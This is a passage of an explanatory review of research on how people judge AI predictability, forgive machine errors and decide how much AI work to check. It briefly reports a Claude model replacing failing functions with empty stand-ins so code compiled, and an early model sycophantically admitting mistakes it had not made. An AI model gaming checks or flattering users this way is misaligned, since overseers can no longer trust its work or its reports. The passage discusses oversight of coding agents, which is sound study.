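The facets of predictability don't always occur together. Someone who has rolled a die for an hour has seen all she needs to, but she still can't predict the next roll. When the researchers asked 20 people what it means to feel that one can predict an AI system, some mentioned experience and others mentioned consistent rules. Not everyone wanted complete predictability, and one person wondered what the point of a system would be if it were too predictable.

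The researchers cut 60 statements about predictability down to six, two for each of three facets, which people rate from 1 to 7. They tested the statements on 200 people who had seen an imaginary program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Ratings were about two points higher for a version with a consistent rule than for one whose decisions looked random, so people can notice randomness in at least some circumstances. Because the correlations between ratings for the three facets were about 0.9, the researchers think a single average is enough for most purposes.

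Another 200 people took part in an experiment with a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program looked up a positive or negative score for each word and added up the scores. This made it easy to follow but prone to odd mistakes, such as classifying "I don't like it!" as positive. The researchers divided participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups used the ordinary program, with various kinds of explanation or none. The other two got no explanations and used versions that added random noise to each word's score, a medium amount for one group and a large amount for the other.

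Each participant saw 20 of the program's decisions, half of them wrong, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. Noise made these predictions less accurate, by roughly 15 percentage points as implied by the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model, with little difference between medium and large amounts. But noise had no detectable effect on how predictable the program felt, and no statistically significant effect on how much people trusted it.

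Across all 200 people, how well they felt they could predict the program was almost unrelated to how accurate their forecasts were, with a correlation of 0.05. But a more complicated analysis, which allowed for trust and other factors, found that people made somewhat better forecasts if they felt more able to predict the program, and worse ones if they trusted it more.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews. Anyone can see that "Tasty food!" is positive, so the program's decision feels predictable even if its scores are partly random. People couldn't judge the coloured shapes this way, so they had to pay attention to what the program did. If they are right, the effect may be strong with language models, which answer in ordinary language about familiar subjects. A user may feel she can predict a chatbot because she knows what a sensible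 person would say.

The experiment is too limited to establish that. It used a simple word-counting program, not a language model, and the researchers warn that the size of the effects may not carry over to other systems. With 25 people in each noisy group, it could have missed a moderate fall in how predictable the program felt, though it did detect the fall in accuracy. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because nobody can forecast random noise. Participants also had little chance to see the program answer the same sentence differently, since only a few sentences appeared twice. Daily users of an AI model have many more chances, but only if they repeat their requests.

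### Can people tell which tasks a model will fail?

Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same request, users would still have to guess which new tasks it could do. They usually guess from the tasks they have already seen it do, as they would with a colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

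For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, their reasons would make sense if they were judging a person. For instance, a wrong answer in chemistry made them doubt that the model could answer a question about metabolism. But language models didn't always fit these expectations. Llama-2, a model from 2023, worked out an economics problem and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

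Because of such surprises, a more capable model can do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. If users realize that the first can do only arithmetic, they will give it only arithmetic problems, and it will answer them all correctly. If they conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong.

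To compare real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results:

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the probability people give it of being right, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, with an average score of 0.569 after rescaling. When a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much, as it might in medicine, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

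The high-stakes ranking makes a small difference look large. The gap is 0.013, and it could be due to chance because the researchers estimated each score from 500 pairs of questions. They also estimated people's expectations with a statistical model trained on the earlier judgements. The scores imply that people would have given each of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, which is a poor forecast. The models are now several generations old, and people have had two more years to learn what language models are good at, so the study can't show how well users forecast today.

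A model could help by saying which of its answers are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each agent, after every task, to rate its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. They looked at two things. The first was whether the ratings were right on average, so that an agent succeeded on about 80% of the tasks it rated at 80. The second was whether it gave higher ratings to its successes than to its failures, which they measured as

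discrimination = chance that a random success has a higher rating than a random failure

A model that rates its confidence at random scores about 0.5 on discrimination, and one that always rates its successes above its failures scores 1.

Recent models' confidence ratings were much closer to their real success rates than those of older models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. Part of the older models' apparent overconfidence on the airline tasks came from faulty tasks in the test. An agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Most agents' ratings looked more accurate once the researchers left out the faulty tasks.

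Models improved less at discrimination, which means giving their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones. Newer models got better at it on the airline tasks, perhaps because a simulated customer's complaints can alert the agent that something has gone wrong. On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved, and some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. For a manager with forty payslips to check, discrimination is more useful than calibration. If a model gets 95% of payslips right and reports 95% confidence in every one, its ratings are accurate on average, but she still has to check all forty to find the two that are wrong.

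## Do people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's?

Suppose a manager checks forty payslips prepared by an AI model and finds mistakes in two. If a clerk had made those mistakes, she would probably have pointed them out and still given him the next payroll. Experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that she may be less forgiving of a machine, at least under some conditions. But the best-known experiments used fixed formulas, which are as deterministic as a spreadsheet. Impatience with machines in general therefore can't explain why people accept deterministic automation but resist AI, unless an AI model's mistakes are easier to notice or harder to excuse.

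### Betting on a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people forecast real outcomes and then bet on either a human or a statistical model. In one, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated each one's eventual percentile among their classmates. The model used the same facts.

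Some participants began by making 15 practice forecasts and learning the right answer after each. Others saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, some saw both their own and the model's, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The task was hard enough that, out of a possible $10, the model would have earned people $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38.

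In another experiment, 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Here the model was far better, missing by about four places on average while people missed by eight. A single forecast counted. A perfect one earned $1, and each place of error cost 15 cents. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data, gives the number of people who chose the model:

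| What people saw before choosing | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, seeing the model's forecasts reduced the share of people who bet on it from 57% to 43%. People's choices hardly changed when they saw their own mistakes.

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, though in the smaller of two airline experiments the difference could have been due to chance. The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own work can't fully explain it.

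Part of the loss of confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected 15, which was still too high but much closer. Those who had seen only their own forecasts also lowered their expectations of themselves, from 17 states to eight, when the true figure was two.

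People who had seen both sets of forecasts still rated their confidence in the model higher than their confidence in themselves (3.36 against 2.90 out of 5), yet 58% of them made the mistake of betting on themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms more willingly when they don't see the errors. Spreadsheet users normally don't see them, so they have nothing to forgive. Participants in these experiments learned the right answer within seconds of each forecast, whereas the wrong ventilation figure for the Edinburgh children's hospital remained in its file for eight years.

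### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people were more willing to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, who weighed 164 pounds. They then read an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. The half told that the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for the half told that it came from other participants.

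The results were similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how much one stranger would be attracted to another (38% against 26%). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics predicted the opposite.

These findings are compatible with the betting experiments because the participants never learned how accurate the algorithm had been. They also compared the algorithm with other people rather than with themselves, and they could move their own answers part of the way towards the algorithm's, whereas the bettors had to choose one forecaster or the other.

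To see how much people favour their own judgement, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance. They found that 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's forecast, and 66% chose it over their own. So people's high opinion of their own judgement explains some of what looks like aversion to machines, but most people still chose the model when they hadn't seen it fail.

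Seventy experts who worked in US national security, by contrast, gave little weight to any advice, human or algorithmic. With the algorithm's advice available, they forecast world events less accurately than members of the public did. An accountant who ignores a chatbot may similarly ignore advice from people.

Even people who appreciated the algorithm underused it. In a follow-up experiment, the algorithm's estimate was based on the estimates of 314 people, so participants would usually have done best to adopt it outright. On average, they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

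### How well has the result held up?

Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the smaller airline experiment with a larger one because some of their similar studies had produced weaker results. The re-analysis confirms their arithmetic, but it uses the same data, so it can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

Some other experiments have found little or no aversion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour answers from humans. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports an experiment in which people took longer to accept clinical advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both about equally often. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people kept preferring a computer program's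 advice after seeing it err. None of these studies repeats the betting experiments, so they limit how far that result applies but do not show that it was wrong.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only when the algorithm is recognizably the best option, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Someone who prefers her doctor to an untested diagnostic program is averse only by the looser definition. The meta-analyses, which found a small average preference for humans, combine studies that use either definition.

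### Mistakes by newcomers

A machine is usually the newcomer in these comparisons, and people may be hard on any newcomer. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this with 1,199 people and two imaginary cases, a college screening applicants and a factory testing loudspeakers. The researchers described either human staff or an algorithm as the usual method, in place for ten years and used by 85% of the field. Participants then read about a test in which one of the two methods made mistakes, such as missing 16 of 30 college applicants who had gone on to fail, and recommended a method for the future.

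| Case | Usual method | Recommended the human after human errors | Recommended the algorithm after the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | Human | 55% | 11% |
| College | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When the algorithm was the usual method, people no longer favoured the human, and in the loudspeaker case they favoured the algorithm. But they still judged the algorithm's mistakes somewhat more harshly than the human's. In the college case, they rated its mistakes as more serious and worrying by 0.31 points on a six-point scale, down from 0.78.

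The participants had nothing at stake, and Tariq and colleagues did not preregister their predictions. Some of the apparent bias may also be sensible. If most of an industry has used a method for ten years, that is evidence that it works, and participants did not know how the other method would have done in the test.

Still, this account helps explain why people tolerate mistakes from compilers and spreadsheets, which a general dislike of machines does not. Both are the usual method for their work. Biologists complained when Excel turned gene names into dates, but they kept using it. AI models are still new in most offices, so people may hold the same mistake against them more. If that is the main reason people forgive AI less, they should become more forgiving as AI models become ordinary, even if the models make just as many mistakes.

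### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

In 2002 the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed that people expect automation to work almost perfectly, an idea now called the perfect automation schema. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann developed the idea in a 2007 review that compared trust in people with trust in machines. On this account, people see a person's mistake as a slip but take a machine's as a sign that it is defective. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes the difference to people blaming circumstances more readily for human errors than for machine errors.

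In further experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues gave participants an automated aid for a detection task. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made people trust and rely on the aid more, whether or not it deserved their trust. Similarly, a picture of how an algorithm examines moles made people more willing to use the algorithm.

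Treating an error as a defect is more reasonable for some machines than for others. If a calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2 even once, its owner should throw it away. A formula that forecasts which students will do well is different, because even the best possible one will sometimes be wrong. An AI model that prepares payslips falls between the two. Payslips have right answers, so the manager can fairly call a wrong one a failure. But the model doesn't work like a calculator, and one failure doesn't make the other 39 payslips worthless.

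High expectations don't fully explain the betting results. In the larger airline experiment, among people who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen its mistakes bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. People also had impossibly high expectations of themselves.

### Do people learn while machines don't?

A clerk who hears about a mistake may not repeat it, which is a good reason to forgive him. In four of their experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Participants rated the human better at learning from mistakes, with averages from 3.67 to 3.91, and gave similar ratings for getting better with practice. They rated the model better at weighing information consistently, with averages from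 2.05 to 2.49.

They were right about the model, which was a fixed formula, but wrong about how much people would learn in the time available. In an experiment where all 206 participants practised with feedback, their forecasts were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 in the paid round. A student's later success is hard to predict from an application, and people can learn little about it from 15 examples. The researchers asked these questions only to explore people's views, so the answers don't show that a belief in human learning caused anyone's bet.

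The belief is better founded for payroll. A clerk has months to learn a rule that someone can explain in a minute, but an AI model may need the same correction every month. A manager who has to explain the overtime rule to the model for the third time has good reason to be less forgiving, even if she never expected it to be perfect.

### A chance of being exactly right

Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed another explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020). They argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. Going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by five units bothers people more than going from 20 units off to 25. People may therefore choose a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right, even if that forecaster's average error is larger.

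For example, a canteen cook has to decide each morning how many lunches to make. A formula always misses the right number by nine, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A colleague's guess is exactly right on half the days and misses by 25 on the others. The formula's average miss is 9 lunches and the colleague's is 12.5. But suppose the cook's annoyance grows with the square root of the miss:

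annoyance = √(size of miss)

Her annoyance with the formula is then √9 = 3 every day. Her annoyance with her colleague is 0 on the good days and √25 = 5 on the bad ones, an average of 2.5. She will prefer the colleague, even though his guesses are off by a total of 125 lunches over ten days, compared with 90 for the formula.

In nine experiments with 4,820 people, Dietvorst and Bharti found this diminishing sensitivity. They also found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) develops the idea, arguing that people care more about being right than about being less wrong on average.

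This counts against the theory that people simply prefer predictable systems. The formula's misses are the same size every day, so a cook who wanted predictability would choose it. Preferring variation can also be sensible. A ring that nearly fits is no use, so a jeweller guessing a size should ask whoever is exactly right most often. Some people may keep using chatbots with uneven answers for a similar reason, if one excellent draft is worth several discarded ones.

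The use of spreadsheets for payroll doesn't show whether people want predictability or perfect answers. A sound spreadsheet gets every payslip exactly right, so people with either preference will choose it. The two theories predict different choices only for work in which no method can be right every time.

The theory also doesn't easily explain the 2015 results. In the larger airline experiment, people, including those who had seen the model err, thought it was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, but many still bet on themselves. Perhaps they didn't compare the two. Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, describes a study in which people learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal and then stuck with human forecasts, although they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst's explanation is that people treat human judgement as the default and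 ask only whether the algorithm is good enough. In the admissions task, someone who wanted forecasts within five percentiles would have seen the model miss that target more than four times in five. They might have rejected it without considering that their own forecasts would miss about six times in seven.

### Constant faults, variable faults and easy tasks

Process operators work with the same machine for hours, so they have more chance than a bettor to learn how it behaves. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) and by Bonnie Muir and Moray (1996), people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could leave its pumps on automatic or control them by hand. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust in the automation, even one that did not harm the plant's performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to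 separate components.

Their results also suggest that the kind of fault matters, since a small fault that varied could reduce trust at least as much as a larger constant one. An operator can work around a constant fault. If a pump always delivers 90% of its setting and she wants 90 litres, she sets it to 100. If it delivers anything from 85% to 95%, she can't choose a setting that is sure to deliver 90 litres.

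This seems to conflict with Dietvorst and Bharti's finding, but the operators could learn a constant fault and correct for it. The cook can't correct the formula, because she doesn't know whether it will be nine lunches too high or too low on a given day. A constant fault therefore does little harm only if the user can see which way it goes and has a chance to adjust. Biologists who knew how Excel treats SEPT1 could adjust, as could users of an invoice tool that always mislabels the same ten suppliers, but users of an AI model that makes a different mistake each month can't.

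People's trust in a machine may depend as much on which tasks it fails at as on how often it fails. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. When it made mistakes on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, and their overall performance suffered. Participants seem to have reasoned that an aid that failed on easy trials couldn't be trusted on difficult ones.

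This reasoning works well for people but less well for language models. Llama-2, for example, solved an economics problem and then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. The reasoning also puts AI models at a disadvantage against older software that makes the same number of errors, because the older software's errors are harder to notice. A spreadsheet adds correctly, and its mistakes are usually in formulas that nobody reads. A compiler's mistakes tend to appear in convoluted code. An AI model may skip a column of a timesheet or miscount the employees, which anyone who looks will see is a mistake a new clerk wouldn't make.

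### Do people react the same way to language models?

Much less of the evidence is about language models, whose users have more options than the bettors did. *The guarded engagement loop* argues that after a mistake, users may change how they work with a language model instead of abandoning it. They can reword the request, ask for another attempt or check the next answer more carefully. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, likewise found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

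Surveys of software developers fit this argument. Their trust in AI-generated code fell between 2024 and 2025, while their use of AI tools rose. Perhaps developers saw more mistakes and kept using the tools with more care. But the newer users may have been more sceptical from the start, which would lower average trust even if no individual's trust fell.

Correcting a machine may reduce trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some participants only marked its answers right or wrong, and others corrected the boxes. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Believing that it was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. Participants generally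 thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

When the researchers switched to a text task, participants adjusted a list of the words that best indicated a paragraph's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. This time, making changes did not lower their trust in the system, and they thought it was improving, although again it wasn't. Neither system was a language model, but office workers make both kinds of correction to a language model's output. On this evidence, fixing wrong totals may lower their trust in the model, while rewording its letters may not.

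Chatbots commonly apologize when a user points out a mistake. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) tested apologies and other responses from a robot that made repeated mistakes while working alongside people. Apologies, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore how trustworthy people found the robot, and denials worked worst. People may react differently to a chatbot, which has no body and usually does a different kind of work.

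It isn't clear that an AI model's apology should restore trust. When a clerk apologizes, he accepts that he was wrong, and he has a reason to be more careful next time because he could lose his job. An AI model may apologize for an answer that was right. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that when users questioned its correct answers, an early model called Claude 1.3 nearly always admitted to mistakes it hadn't made. Newer models may do this less. But if a model apologizes whether or not it has made a mistake, the user can't learn anything from the apology and would do better to check the new answer.

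In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust recovered gradually after a fault as operators saw the plant working properly again. Someone who stops using a system never gets that evidence. This made little difference with the admissions formula, which would have been no better a year later. But developers replace AI models every few months, so someone who gave up on one last year may be basing their opinion on a model that has since been replaced.

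## When do people hand work to AI without checking all of it?

A manager who gives a newer AI model another chance has to decide how much of its work to check. Checking everything may take as long as doing the job herself, but if she checks nothing, she won't know when it goes wrong. Most people check some of the work they get from staff and spreadsheets. The best evidence on how much they check with AI comes from programming, because software companies record who approved what.

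### When is a check worth its cost?

On average, a check pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an item is wrong, *d* is the share of errors that the check catches, *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking one item.

Suppose a firm uses an AI model to copy supplier invoices into its accounts. Checking an invoice costs $5 of a bookkeeper's time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $500. If the model gets 2% of invoices wrong, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, which is more than it costs. If the model gets only 1% wrong, a check saves $4, and the firm would do better to skip it. The break-even error rate is 1.25%.

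A model's work can need checking in one job but not in another. If a typical mistake cost $5,000, a check would be worth up to $40 even at an error rate of 1%. A café that uses the model to sort old photographs could tolerate far more mistakes. The formula also helps explain why programmers don't read what their compilers produce. Reading machine code is slow and catches few of the compiler's errors, which are rare to begin with.

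### How many clean results are enough?

The firm has to estimate the error rate, *p*, from invoices that somebody has checked. If errors are independent, the chance that *n* invoices in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct invoices in a row is about 5%. After 300 invoices without an error, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. When no errors are found, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of invoices checked. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

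The bookkeeper misses one error in five, though, so some of the 300 invoices in which she found nothing wrong may still contain errors. Allowing for this raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.25%, the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. A sample of 300 is also too small to rule out rare disasters. If the model had a one in 10,000 chance of paying any given invoice a thousand times over, the firm would have only a 3% chance of seeing it happen in 300 invoices.

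The payroll manager can test a model on last year's 480 payslips, which she knows are correct. If the model reproduces all of them, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.6%. Suppose a wrong payslip costs the firm £60 to correct, and a three-minute check costs £1 and catches 90% of errors. Checking then saves money only if the error rate is above about 1.9%, so it looks as if she can stop checking.

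But the 480 payslips belong to only forty people, and a model that handles someone's contract correctly in January will probably do so in February. That is reassuring for those forty, but she may have only forty independent results to go on for anyone new, which puts the upper bound at about 7%. She should therefore keep checking the payslips of new starters and of anyone whose hours or contract have changed in a way the trial didn't cover.

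Her results also stop being a reliable guide when the provider replaces the model. She could guard against this by checking ten of the forty payslips at random each month. A sample this small would usually reveal that the model had broken down, but it would often miss occasional errors. If an update made eight payslips wrong, the sample would include at least one of them 92% of the time, compared with 44% if only two were wrong.

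Few people who use AI models do this arithmetic. It is still a useful standard for judging what they do.

### People want some control, but not much

People check a model's work only if they are willing to use the model, and they are more willing when they have some control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in experiments that this held even when people could adjust an algorithm's forecasts only slightly. The size of the permitted change made little difference, and people who could adjust the forecasts made better predictions as a result.

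Slight adjustments do little harm to a forecast that would have been somewhat wrong anyway, but changing a correct payslip by £2 makes it wrong. A payroll manager might instead get a similar feeling of control from choosing which payslips to review or being able to stop a payment.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, about the same size as the average preference for humans over AI in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect, 0.55 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, then about 65% of the time a random person who had the changed setting would be more favourable towards the algorithm than a random person who didn't.

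Reducing people's aversion to an algorithm helps only if the algorithm is good enough to use. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest that researchers next try telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, or describing the task as more objective. Either might persuade people to use a bad algorithm as easily as a good one, because neither helps them recognise a wrong answer. It is also unclear how far such results apply to professionals, since 20 of the 22 experiments on correct reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

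### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user's permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn this requirement off. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, so approving every action would take a lot of time.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, a level they reached after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces parts of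 the study.

These two changes are consistent with each other. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to stop it when it goes wrong. Experienced users may therefore have replaced one way of supervising with another. The figures don't show which group caught more mistakes or how many users read the finished code.

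Anthropic thinks the gradual change suggests that trust builds with use. It acknowledges that some users may have always wanted fewer requests and taken a while to change the default setting. People who disliked the agent's work also probably quit long before their 750th session, so the remaining users would be more trusting on average even if nobody's trust had risen.

Over three months, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Anthropic's agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic argues that models could already do more on their own than people let them. This may be true, but Anthropic earns money when people let its agent do more.

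Requiring approval for every action isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after too many requests. In the checking rule, they still spend *c* on every request while *d* falls towards zero. A user who ignores routine steps and carefully checks the few that could delete something may catch more errors with less effort.

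On the hardest tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This helps if the agent asks at the right moments, but agents have often been poor at recognizing which of their own answers are wrong.

### Work that a machine can test

People can sensibly leave a large amount of AI work unread if they have an easy way to test it. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days and added just over a million lines of code. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours to read them all, or roughly two years of full-time work.

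Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. These were in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions of the program. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million separate checks of what Bun should do. Sumner accepted the translation only when every test passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports, and he made sure that the tests weren't being skipped.

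The Rust compiler was another easy check. Many of Bun's crashes had come from memory mistakes, such as using memory after the program had released it, and Rust's compiler rejects most code with such mistakes. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the new code, and about 64 copies of Claude worked through them together.

Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that had written it, and they were instructed to assume the change was wrong. They found bugs in code that the compiler had accepted. Copies of the same model may miss the same bugs, so the reviews would have been a much weaker safeguard without the tests.

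Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Even so, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that were causing errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but didn't do its job. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours. If he had relied on the compiler alone, he might have accepted an incomplete program.

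By July, people had found 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed, and Sumner's team had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and did necessary work. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that goes to users, so the program failed for some users even though it worked for its developers.

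Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, compared with those 19 faults. He estimates that the translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices, and that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and he writes that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Willison (2026) found evidence in his own copy of Claude Code that it runs on the Rust version.

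Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of its models before its release, so he has an interest in the project's success. The 19 faults are only the ones that somebody has noticed. But the case illustrates what has to be in place before people can leave a million lines mostly unread. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* stresses the preparation, which began with three hours of planning before Claude wrote any code. The tests had taken years to accumulate.

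Most offices have nothing like them. The payroll manager can use last year's payslips in much the same way on a small scale, but someone who asks for a condolence letter has to read it to check it.

### When reviewers run out of time

Firms may also check less because they have more work than anyone can read. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 of these pull requests, by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

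The company met its target in the tenth month. By then, it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
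| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were reviewing more pull requests, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from about 89 to about 211, while the number that no colleague had looked at rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

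Human review became less common because the queue had grown, not because reviewers had decided that AI's code needed less attention than their colleagues' code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowed for their size, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through after only an automated review.

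The effect of this on quality is uncertain. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they didn't seem to spend more of their time fixing mistakes soon after an AI-written change. These measures would show a sudden collapse in quality, but they can miss bugs that take months to appear and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit its spending on it.

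People didn't review every change thoroughly before AI, either. At first, one pull request in nine got no human review, and about half were approved without comment. Reviewers who left no comment may have read the changes carefully and found nothing to say, or may have only glanced at the title before approving.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines a wider group, the public AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Some of the difference may therefore come from who uses AI most rather than from how reviewers treat AI-generated code.

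The same analysis found that work by "fleet operators", its term for people whose output shows the strongest signs of automation, got much less review than other people's. The review rate for their work fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30%. Because the earlier rate was already lower than other people's, agents may have made an existing habit worse.

Reviewers also use AI to cope with the extra work. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% had used AI to help them understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 13% and 23% had let AI write review comments on its own, but 89% checked whether AI's comments on a pull request were valid. The interviews suggest that the growing number of pull requests led people to use AI for review, though the survey can't establish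 this.

### Limits on what a mistake can do

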